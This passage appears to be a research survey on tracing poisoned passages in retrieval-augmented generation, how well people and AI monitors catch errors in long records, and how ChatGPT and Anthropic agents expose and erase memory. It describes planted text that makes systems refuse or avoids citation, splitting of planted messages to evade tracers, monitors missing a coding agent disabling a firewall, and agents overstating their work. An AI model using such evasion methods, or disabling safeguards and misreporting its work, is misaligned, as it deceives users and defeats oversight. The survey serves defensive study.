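*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method that starts from a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. It retrieves the five passages that best match the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It removes the flagged passages and searches again until it has five unflagged ones. In stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, it classified at least 97.4 per cent of the candidates correctly. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted passages and wrongly flagged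 at most 2.7 per cent of the others.

The researchers then ask the original question again. If the model still gives the wrong answer, they conclude that the answer didn't come from planted text and may reflect what the model learned in training. This test is useful for distinguishing errors that come from the store from those that come from the weights, but it works only if the trace has found all the planted text.

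*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on planted passages that made the system refuse to answer. On two datasets, RAGForensics missed 54 to 87 per cent of these passages because their instructions also misled the model judging them. Across five datasets, the system still refused in 55 to 97 per cent of cases after the clean-up. An operator who relied on asking the question again would have wrongly concluded that the store was clean.

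Their own method, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's assessment of each passage. It ranks the whole store by similarity to the question and gives the model the first five passages, then the next five, and so on. It stops when only half of the batches tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. If the planted passages affect only the first batch, it stops after two batches and has ten candidate passages. If they affect the first three, it stops after six and has 30.

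RAGOrigin then scores each candidate on how similar it is to the question, how well it helps a small model predict the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then uses a clustering program to divide the candidates into two groups and flags the group with the higher average. In tests on nine kinds of attack and five stores, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1 per cent of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the others. These rates cover only the candidates, usually a few dozen at most, so even at 3 per cent RAGOrigin wrongly flags fewer than one passage per trace on average. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

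Both methods run the search again instead of reading a saved retrieval log, so they can't find a planted document that somebody has since deleted. A full log would still include it. But checking only the logged passages may miss other planted ones that rank just below the cutoff and move up once the first ones are gone. When Zhang and colleagues limited RAGOrigin to the top five passages, it missed 35 to 80 per cent of the planted ones in six of the nine attacks. The clustering probably caused some of these misses, because it always makes two groups and clears some passages even when all five are planted.

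Planted text is harder to trace when the prompt contains the full archive. The model reads every document whatever the question, so a planted passage can affect the answer without resembling the question. Ranking passages by similarity to the question might put it near the bottom, and an investigator would have to trace the whole prompt instead.

### Passages designed to avoid detection

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and AttnTrace also tested their methods on planted passages designed to fool them. In RAGForensics, some of these passages included the correct answer or claimed to support it. The method missed at most 4.7 per cent of them, with a false alarm rate of up to 4.3 per cent. RAGOrigin added one of three things to each planted passage: a harmless text relevant to the question, a planted text aimed at a different question, or a string of characters chosen to lower the passage's scores. On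 Natural Questions, its method missed almost none of these passages and wrongly flagged no more than 4 per cent of the others.

AttnTrace is harder to fool than one might expect, because a passage that receives little attention tends to have little effect on the answer. When the researchers adjusted a single planted passage to draw less attention but still produce the wrong answer, AttnTrace ranked it first in every successful attack.

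Dividing the planted message among four places in the prompt was more effective at evading tracing. When AttnTrace flagged five passages, it found 77 to 87 per cent of the parts. Flagging ten raised this to between 88 and 98 per cent, but more than half of the flagged passages contained no planted text. According to Wang and colleagues, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin did poorly on these divided messages because they evaluate each passage separately. The test somewhat overstates the danger, since these attacks mostly failed against the target model until the researchers removed the user's instruction.

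Asking a model to cite the passages behind an answer is much less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' TracLLM study, GPT-4o cited 78 to 88 per cent of the planted passages among retrieved text. When the passages included an instruction not to cite them, it cited only 37 to 55 per cent.

The teams that built the tracers also designed most of these disguises, so the results don't show how well the tracers would work against an outsider with more time and different ideas.

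### Tracing through an agent's earlier steps

An agent may act on something it read many steps earlier and has since restated several times. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that, at turn 28 of a conversation, promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. An ordinary trace points to turn 27, which only confirms that the booking is cancelled, but the promise rests on turn 24, where the assistant decided that the customer was eligible. It based that decision on the customer's health problem, from turn 23, and an insurance record from turn 9, which it had looked up using a customer number from turn 3.

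The researchers call this failure provenance collapse. Later turns incorporate the original source's content, and the final statement draws on those turns, so an ordinary trace stops at them without reaching the source.

Tokengeist repeats the trace backwards through the conversation. It applies a scorer such as AT2 to the final statement and selects up to three earlier turns. If the assistant wrote a selected turn, Tokengeist traces that turn in the same way. If the turn is a tool result, it traces where the details of the assistant's request for that result came from. A branch ends at a message from the user or the system, or after eight steps. Tokengeist then drops any link that scores below 85 per cent of the strongest link from the same turn. Tokengeist needs only the transcript, so a small open model can trace a conversation that a closed model wrote.

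The benchmark has 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. In its airline and retail conversations, which average 27 turns, ordinary tracing with the two best scorers found 18 per cent of the original sources, and Tokengeist found 87 per cent. Tokengeist was less accurate at identifying the links between turns, although with Llama-3.1-8B and average attention the F₁ score for these links rose from 20 to 53 per cent.

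The main tests contained no planted text. Language models wrote the answer key, and people checked only part of it. The key records which turns contain the information behind a statement rather than what caused the model to write it, so it might omit an instruction that changed the agent's choice without supplying any facts.

The 87 per cent figure also covers only the user and system messages where a trace ends. A misleading web page would reach the agent as a tool result, in the middle of the path. The F₁ score for all relevant turns, including tool results, is therefore a better guide, and it was between 61 and 72 per cent for the two best scorers on Llama and Qwen. AttnTrace was the most accurate method on planted passages but the weakest of the three attention-based scorers here, so a good result on planted text doesn't guarantee one on ordinary conversation content.

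### How long planted text keeps working

None of these studies compared how long planted text lasts in the two designs, but some differences follow from how they work. Text pasted into a single prompt affects only that session, while text in a store can affect every later session whose search returns it. Stored text also remains as a record that an investigator can find and delete, but a prompt may be gone unless somebody saved it.

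This contrast assumes the long prompt is used only once. If the property company sends the same 400 documents with every question, a forged letter among them lasts as long as it would in a store. It also reaches the model in every session, while with retrieval it does so only when the search returns it. In both designs, the company can keep the letter out of later sessions by deleting the file, but this doesn't help in sessions where the model has already read it.

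Tracing can also work well when the store is an agent's memory. The TracLLM team planted three records in the memory of a healthcare agent, then searched the 50 records the agent had read for those behind its harmful actions. The search found 98 to 100 per cent of the planted records. Removing the flagged records cut the attack's success rate from 74–93 per cent to at most 7 per cent. However, the planted records were still in their original wording.

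Text from one session can also affect later sessions through records the agent derives from it. Suppose the agent reads a web page on Monday that gives a false end date for the Hull lease, and writes "Hull lease ends 2029" in its notes. On Friday, in a new session, it tells a manager that the lease ends in 2029. Tracing the answer through Friday's prompt correctly leads to the note, but the note looks like the agent's own work, and the web page isn't in the prompt. If the agent wrote the date in three notes and Friday's search returned only one, deleting that note leaves two others that can produce the same answer.

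To find the page, the investigator needs a transcript of Monday's session and a provenance record linking the note to that session. Tokengeist might then continue the trace, but Tang and colleagues leave memory that lasts between sessions to future work. Without the transcript and provenance record, the company can delete the note but can't identify the page, and the agent may read the page again and write the same note.

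## Reader studies: what people and AI monitors catch

An investigator can trace a wrong answer only after somebody notices that it is wrong. Saved prompts, retrieval logs and citations can reveal the error only if somebody reads them and recognises it. In experiments, people seldom opened the sources an assistant offered, and AI monitors missed events in very long records that they caught in short ones.

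### How often people open a source

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to write a short essay on a disputed policy with help from an assistant that searched the web. Four groups saw the assistant's sources in different layouts, and a fifth saw none. In the logs, people hovered over sources about 25 times on average when the sources appeared in a list under each answer or in a sidebar. But in every layout, the average person clicked on fewer than one source in the whole session.

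*Seeing to Think?* (2026) tested the same four layouts on 372 people, who had to cite at least four sources in their essays. On average, each person opened sources 1.2 to 4.5 times, depending on the layout, and read them for 23 to 69 seconds in a session of about 23 minutes. Essays in every layout cited about 5.4 sources on average, so people regularly cited pages they hadn't opened.

Paid volunteers have little at stake, so a manager about to give notice on a warehouse would probably check more carefully. Still, professionals skip checks too. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check a paper's references thoroughly.

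### Citations, trust and wrong answers

A citation can make an answer more convincing even if nobody follows it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions.

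Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The evidence that random citations raise trust is limited, because the main text directly compares them with uncited answers only when participants had checked the citations. In that comparison, the averages were about the same (7.55 and 7.73).

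Participants checked the citations in 9.77 per cent of the answers that had them, and "checking" meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. People who checked trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment didn't record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether checking caught errors.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions after seeing a response from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The table shows the results for the questions the assistant got wrong.

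| Response contained | Accepted the wrong answer (%) | Confidence (1–7) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2 | 4.92 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 82.8 | 5.47 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 68.2 | 5.43 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9 | 5.61 | 1.44 |

When people saw sources without an explanation, they accepted fewer wrong answers but took about 30 seconds longer per question. They also became more confident, although most still gave the wrong answer. Adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit.

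Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they had sources but didn't click on them. This difference may partly reflect who chose to click.

The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate, so someone who opened one could see that the assistant was wrong. None of these experiments tested sources that support a wrong answer, as the Hull lease does.

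### The whole document or a few passages

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a comparison of the two designs. They gave 162 people 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science news articles, about details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 per cent of the statements were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, which they could search. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the statement by BM25, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

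| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Statements accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Trust in the AI's statements (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong statements caught (%), estimated | 74 | 81 | 40 |
| Right statements rejected (%), estimated | 9 | 16 | 2 |

The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from its averages, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of each group's statements were wrong. The share of wrong statements caught is then

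w = ½ + (share judged correctly − share accepted) / 0.6

The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but they made different mistakes. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly every statement and missed most of the errors. The model had been told to justify each statement, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. People with three paragraphs caught at least as many errors as those with the full article and were about 13 seconds faster, but they also rejected more correct statements. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject statements they couldn't confirm from the paragraphs. On lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full text were most accurate, although their lead over those with paragraphs wasn't statistically significant.

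This is reasonable evidence that narrowing the text helps a reader, but the conditions favoured the retrieved paragraphs. The source was always one short article, so the search was unlikely to miss anything. The software also used the AI's finished statement as its query, whereas a RAG system searches before the model has answered. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working from retrieved passages were faster but missed more key information.

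Highlighting the relevant sentence inside the full document might combine the speed of a short passage with access to the rest, but the trial didn't test this. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) offers limited evidence of how people would use such highlights. Its software could mark the claims in an article that needed checking, and 15 of 22 participants started from those marks. Few assumed the software had found every claim that needed checking, and one complained that it marked very long sentences, which then needed trimming by hand.

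People also can't rely on experience to know when to check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant and then updated their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 67 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. Participants had no sources to consult. The property company's manager would similarly get no feedback on the Hull date until the landlord wrote to object.

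### AI monitors and long records

Because people can't read records of this length, many companies have another language model read them. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures such a monitor's miss rate, which is the share of misbehaviour it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless behaviour it flags.

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested how AI monitors' miss rate changes with the length of the record. They took records in which a coding agent turns off a firewall and added 800,000 tokens of harmless work before them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original records. The researchers had adjusted the instructions to keep each model's false alarm rate below 2 per cent on clean records.

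Detection was worst in the middle of a record. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the original record and 100,000 after it, Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning caught only 5 per cent of cases. With extended reasoning, its detection rate fell much less. More reasoning usually helped the other models too, though it did not help GPT-5.4 on the firewall records.

These results may not describe the best current monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and nobody appears to have published the same test on them. An operator can run a version of the test with little effort by inserting a known fault at several places in a real record and counting how often the monitor flags it.

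Results from related tasks point the same way but are weaker. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini passed a code audit in 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and in 3 of 10 with about 299,000. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four flagship models doing long searches gave up, or offered uncertain wrong answers, long before their windows were full.

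Extra length can also help a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study that used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, found that misbehaviour tended to be easier to detect when the agent had written out more reasoning. That reasoning is about the decision itself, whereas Martin and Roger added unrelated work.

### Splitting and condensing the record

One remedy is to run the monitor repeatedly as the session goes on, each time on everything so far. A dangerous action is then near the end of at least one of the prompts. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks improved detection. If the record reaches L tokens and the monitor runs k times at equal intervals, it reads

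L(k + 1) / 2

tokens in total. Twenty checks on an 800,000-token record come to 8.4 million tokens, or about $67 at $8 per million. If the server reuses its cache and charges 20 cents per million for the repeated text, the cost falls to about $8.

An even simpler method is to remind the monitor what to look for. Martin and Roger inserted a reminder after every tool call, which helped with obvious attacks but not with the subtler firewall cases that had 300,000 tokens on either side.

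An operator could also cut the record into pieces and check each separately. This keeps each prompt short, but the monitor can't connect events in different pieces. If an agent opens the letter about "the premises" in the second piece and reports 2027 in the thirtieth, neither piece contains both the evidence and the mistake.

Condensing the record keeps distant events together. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had one model extract a list of relevant facts from an agent's banking session, and another judge the session from that list alone. They scored suspicion from 1 to 5 and measured

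gap = average score for bad sessions − average score for harmless ones

On records longer than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap close to zero when it read everything at once, so it could no longer tell good sessions from bad. When it read the list of facts instead, the gap was above 1.5 for most types of violation.

That comparison favours the method, because the extracting model had separate instructions for each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour. The list's neutral wording also sometimes removed the signs that a series of payments was suspicious, and the judge then scored the session too low. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which the final monitor receives only the steps that an earlier monitor selected from the full record, so it cannot catch anything the earlier one left out.

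### When the record is there but the comparison isn't

A monitor may have a complete record and still lack what it needs to judge it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studies assistants that serve several customers and may give one customer another's private data. If the assistant states a plausible address, the record of the conversation looks the same whether the address is the customer's own or somebody else's. Xu shows that for any monitor that reads one record,

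balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks the monitor blocks and the share of clean records it approves. P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of clean and leaking records, and TV measures how far apart they are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When TV is 0, no monitor can do better than chance.

When the assistant gave an obviously wrong kind of value, such as a blood group for an address (TV = 1), a 20-line program caught every leak, while nine language models averaged only 60.9 per cent. In a related test, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. For the harder leaks, models given the customer's true stored value reached 68.2 per cent, and adding an explicit rule for comparing it with the answer brought all six models in that test to 100 per cent.

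Most of these models are old, and the newest one named is Claude Sonnet 4, so the averages probably understate what current monitors can do. The limit for TV = 0 doesn't depend on the model. For the Hull lease, a monitor needs the letter as well as the answer, and it will do better if told to look for later documents that change a lease than if asked to look for mistakes.

### One fault, two monitors

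Suppose the property company runs 1,000 long agent sessions, each with a record of about 600,000 tokens. It wants to find the sessions in which the agent seriously overstated its work, for instance by claiming to have read all 400 leases after opening 250. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of coding sessions. At that rate, the company would have 18 such sessions.

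One monitor reads each full record. As a bad case, give it the 95 per cent miss rate that Martin and Roger measured for Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, although they tested a different fault. Another monitor reads only passages that a search picks from the record. If the search returns the decisive passage with probability s, and the monitor recognises it in a short prompt with probability d, then

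share caught = s × d

The table uses assumed values of 0.6 for s and 0.9 for d. It also includes a better full-record monitor with an assumed miss rate of 20 per cent.

| Monitor | Caught | Overlooked in the text it read | Absent from the text it read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, 95% miss rate | 0.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Full record, 20% miss rate | 14.4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Retrieved passages | 9.7 | 1.1 | 7.2 |

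Retrieved passages are better when s exceeds the full-record detection rate divided by d. The search has to find the decisive passage more than 6 per cent of the time to beat the weak full-record monitor, and more than 89 per cent of the time to beat the better one. If each monitor also flags 2 per cent of the 982 clean sessions, each raises about 20 false alarms. Staff would then find roughly one real case among 21 flags from the weak full-record monitor, and ten among 29 from the monitor with retrieved passages.

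The misses also need different fixes. A better model, more reasoning or a reminder might catch the 17 cases that the weak monitor overlooked, because the evidence was in its prompt, but none of these would catch the 7 that the search left out. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 10.8 of the 18 from these passages.

The value of 0.6 for s may be too high for this fault. The agent didn't open the other 150 leases, but no passage records this, so a search for one would fail. A short program that counts the files opened would detect the fault without a language model.

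On the Hull question, a monitor that receives the same five passages as the assistant would approve the answer 2027 every time. A monitor that reads the full record but has a 95 per cent miss rate is nearly useless, but it has some chance of connecting "the premises" with the warehouse.

### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have given auditors the same decision to check under both designs. Irons and colleagues compared a short article with extracts from it. Martin and Roger compared long records with short ones but didn't test searching the long ones. A useful trial would need professional auditors and an archive too large to read, such as the 400 leases.

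The answers should be identical in every group, so that only the record differs. Researchers could run both designs on several hundred questions and keep those on which they gave the same answer, right or wrong. Each auditor would then receive one of three records:

1. the full prompt, with an ordinary text search;
2. the retrieval log and the wording of the retrieved passages;
3. the same log and passages, with permission to search the whole store.

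The third group matters because a company with an external store can usually search it, so limiting auditors to the log would make retrieval look worse than it is. The wrong answers should include some that a retrieved passage contradicts, some that depend on a document the search missed, and some that came from the model's weights but carry a supporting citation. Otherwise the result would depend mostly on which kind of error the researchers chose.

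The researchers would give everyone the same time limit and record how many wrong answers each group caught, how many right ones it rejected, how long it took and which documents it opened. They would need about 95 independent judgements of one kind of error in each group to detect a difference between catching 40 and 60 per cent of those errors, and more if each auditor judged several. They could also give current AI monitors the same three records at little extra cost, placing the decisive document at different points in the full prompt.

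## Deployed assistants: what users and operators can see and erase

In the trial proposed above, each auditor would get a complete record of some kind, but people who use commercial assistants see only what the maker shows them. ChatGPT and Anthropic's agents both save text in an external store and place some of it in the context window of later sessions. ChatGPT shows its users mainly a summary of that store, while Anthropic gives developers the files themselves.

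### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of short entries called saved memories. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest memory system, explains that ChatGPT wrote these entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Users could read every entry and delete any of them, but the entries tended to go out of date.

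In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that selects details from past chats for ChatGPT to carry forward. At first it only supplemented the list of saved memories. The selected details can change as ChatGPT reassesses what is useful, so OpenAI's *How does reference saved memories work* advises people to put anything ChatGPT should always remember on the saved list.

In June 2026, OpenAI began releasing a version that replaces that arrangement with a single system built on the background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

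OpenAI tested the three generations on how well ChatGPT recalls facts about a user. The Decoder reports success rates of 41.5 per cent with the 2024 list, 67.9 per cent with the 2025 combination and 82.8 per cent with the new system. Scores for following a user's preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and scores for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent.

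These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what it has stored, not whether a user can find out what it has stored or whether a deleted fact stays out of later answers. An assistant could improve on all three scores while becoming harder to audit, as ChatGPT probably has in some respects.

ChatGPT's new memory system rewrites its own memories. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The new wording is more useful to the traveller, but somebody investigating a bad answer from June needs the June wording, which the current summary no longer contains. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists version history among the controls that some plans offer for saved memories.

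Some users also miss the explicit list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person says they used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change disruptive. For that purpose, it matters that entries stay exactly as the user left them.

### What ChatGPT put on the saved list

The best independent evidence concerns the older list. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users who had requested their data from OpenAI, as European data protection law allows, and then donated it. The files contained 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, and 65 of the 80 users had at least one entry.

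The researchers found the entries by searching for messages to an internal tool named "bio", which ChatGPT used to write to the list. Each of these messages linked to the one before it, so the researchers could trace each entry back to the user message that triggered it. The data export therefore worked as a simple provenance record for the saved list. The same method wouldn't work on a summary that a background process writes from many chats, because no single message triggers it.

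ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without an explicit request. Only 84 entries followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of the list as relying on strong cues, although the company did tell users on its help pages that ChatGPT might save useful details unasked.

The true share may be somewhat below 96 per cent. Dash and colleagues detected requests by matching phrases, so they may have missed one worded as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The phrases quoted in the paper are all English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. If the search had no translations, it would have missed requests in other languages. Even so, requests would have to be several times more common than the search found to make up a quarter of the list.

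About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7 per cent contained data from the specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with the human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. A user's list may still hold sensitive information they never chose to save, and they would have to open it to find out.

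The study also asked how faithfully the entries reflected what people had written. Its headline figure of 84 per cent is easy to misread as the share of accurate memories. It is an average of

overlap = words of the entry that also appear in the user's text / words in the entry

and the "text" here includes the user's whole history together with memories that ChatGPT had written earlier. Measured against the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63 per cent, and against the triggering message alone it was 47 per cent. Dash and colleagues take the rise from 63 to 84 per cent as a sign that older memories may influence new ones. If so, part of the 84 per cent measures agreement between ChatGPT and its own notes.

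Word overlap is also a weak test of accuracy. If a manager writes, "The Hull lease ends in 2031, not 2027", and ChatGPT saves "Hull lease ends in 2027", the entry scores 100 per cent because every word in it appears in the message, even though the year is wrong.

In a separate, more informative check, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's full history. It rated 77 per cent of entries as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, 14 per cent as reasonable inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. On a sample of 50 entries, its ratings agreed with those of two of the researchers about 94 per cent of the time.

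Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because the supporting text was in an uploaded file that the judge never saw. Others were for small inferences. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and the list then recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right and does little harm if it's wrong. A similar guess would matter more if someone asked about the symptoms of an illness on behalf of a relative, because the list could then record that the user has the illness.

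About 185 of the 2,050 entries (nine per cent) had weak support or none, or roughly three for each person who had a list. A user could find and delete those three on a list of separate sentences, but in a prose profile the same mistakes would be in the middle of paragraphs. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the new system.

### The memory summary and the Sources panel

ChatGPT now gives users two views of its memory. The memory summary helps them inspect what the system has gathered about them. A panel called Sources sometimes appears under an answer and lists the past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed to it. Sources comes closer to attribution than the summary does, because it concerns one particular answer.

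OpenAI states that the summary and the sources may both be incomplete. The summary is a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". A user who finds nothing about a subject in either place therefore can't conclude that ChatGPT has no information about it, or that such information didn't affect an answer.

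Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, which OpenAI suggests as another way to review memory, though the reply may be incomplete too.

The panel also disappears when a user shares a conversation through a link. If the property company's manager sends a colleague the chat about the Hull lease, the colleague can read the answer but not the list of memories behind it. This makes the answer harder to check for the colleague, who is best placed to review it with fresh eyes.

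Memory can influence an answer before the model starts to write it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a search for restaurants. The answer then cites web pages that support it, but a different user would have received different pages. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal memory's influence, so an auditor would need the wording of the search as well as its results.

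ChatGPT users can run a crude test of whether personalization affects an answer. Before starting a temporary chat, they can select "Unpersonalized", which leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins. They can then ask the same question there and in an ordinary new chat. If the answers differ consistently over several attempts, at least one of these three probably caused the difference.

The experiment removes all memories at once, so it can't identify which one was responsible. To test one memory, the user has to delete it and ask again, and OpenAI warns that deletions take time to reach the rest of the system. A switch that hid a single memory for one chat would let users run this leave-one-out test without deleting anything.

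OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in its regulated enterprise workspaces, and its contract for US patient data does not cover the feature. Administrators can switch it on, but OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when they use it.

### Every place to delete from

Suppose the manager once told ChatGPT that the Hull lease ends in 2027 and now wants that statement gone. OpenAI lists the places where remembered information may have to be removed:

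- the memory summary
- saved memories
- regular chats and archived chats
- files in the user's Library, where ChatGPT keeps uploaded documents
- connected apps, such as Gmail

Custom instructions are not on this list, but memory can draw on them, so a user who wrote the date there has to remove it there too.

Many available controls do less than their names suggest. The table lists what each one removes and leaves, according to the same help page.

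| Action | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Select "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, though ChatGPT should raise the subject less | The original chat, file or email |
| Turn memory off | No past chats | Chats from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns memory on again |
| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
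| Delete a saved memory | That entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete a chat | That chat | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and saved memories |
| Disconnect an app | Future access to the app | Past chats that already used its content |

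When Yao and colleagues tested instructions to forget an item, the agents stopped bringing it up but still had it. "Don't mention this again" works in a similar way. That may be enough for a painful subject the user doesn't want to hear about, but it doesn't help when a wrong date needs to stop affecting the advice.

The order of deletion probably matters as well. The new system builds its memory from past chats, so if a user clears the summary but keeps the chat about Hull, ChatGPT could write the same sentence again. It seems safer to delete the chats, files and other sources first, then the summary, and to check the summary again some days later.

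ChatGPT's memory is a real-world example of derived records remaining after their source is deleted. Saleh and colleagues produced the same result in the laboratory, where summaries remained. OpenAI clearly warns users about this, but users have no provenance record that would locate the copies for them. They have to remember or search for every chat in which they mentioned the lease.

A researcher could measure how well deletion works by giving two sets of test accounts the same history, with an invented fact added to one set. The researcher would delete the fact from a single place in some of those accounts and from every listed place in the others, wait 30 days, and then question both sets. The accounts that never had the fact would show how often ChatGPT guesses it. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the 2026 system.

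### Memory that developers can open as files

Anthropic took a different approach for Managed Agents, a service on which companies build and run their own agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory made of ordinary files, which the agent reads and writes with the same tools it uses for other files. Developers can open the files, export them and edit them through the programming interface. They can also make a memory store read-only for some agents. For example, a customer-service agent could then read company policy but not change it.

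An audit log records every change and shows which agent and session a memory came from. Developers can restore an earlier version of a memory and redact content from its history.

Such a log would help in the earlier case of the false end date, which an agent took from a web page on Monday and repeated to a manager on Friday. The investigator could see that the note "Hull lease ends 2029" came from Monday's session and go to that session's transcript. The log doesn't identify the web page, so the investigator would still have to find it among everything the agent read on Monday, perhaps with a tracing tool.

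Once the company knows that the page was false, it can also use the log to list every memory that Monday's session wrote and check each one. But if the agent read the note on Tuesday and used it in a new plan, the log connects that plan only with Tuesday's session, so somebody has to notice that Tuesday's session had read the note. The log records which session wrote each file, which is less than the complete record of sources that brought recovery to zero in AfterDeleteBench.

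Rollback conflicts with deletion, because a system that can restore old versions has to keep them, and they may contain text that someone wanted erased. If a developer deletes "Hull lease ends 2029" from the current file, future sessions will read the corrected version, but the sentence stays in the history until the developer redacts it there too. This suits an audit fairly well, because the company can correct a mistake at once, investigate it using the old text, and then erase that text.

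Anthropic also has a background process called dreaming. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of developer notes on the service, describes it as a job that runs between sessions, reads a memory store along with past transcripts, and writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The job never changes the old store, so an auditor can compare the two line by line and see what it altered, which ChatGPT's users can't do with their summary. But a company that wants to erase a lease must delete it from both stores.

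The comparison with ChatGPT is not quite fair, because ChatGPT serves hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would never read an audit log, while Anthropic's Managed Agents serves developers who are paid to read them. The company that built the agent can see everything in a Managed Agents store, but a tenant who talks to that company's assistant sees only what the company decides to show.

A readable store also doesn't show what the model read. Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each task. The right rule reached the agent on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. An auditor who found the rule in the store might think the agent had ignored it, when on most occasions the agent had never received it. To inspect a past decision, an auditor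 needs a log of reads as well as a log of changes.

### Notes that pile up or go stale

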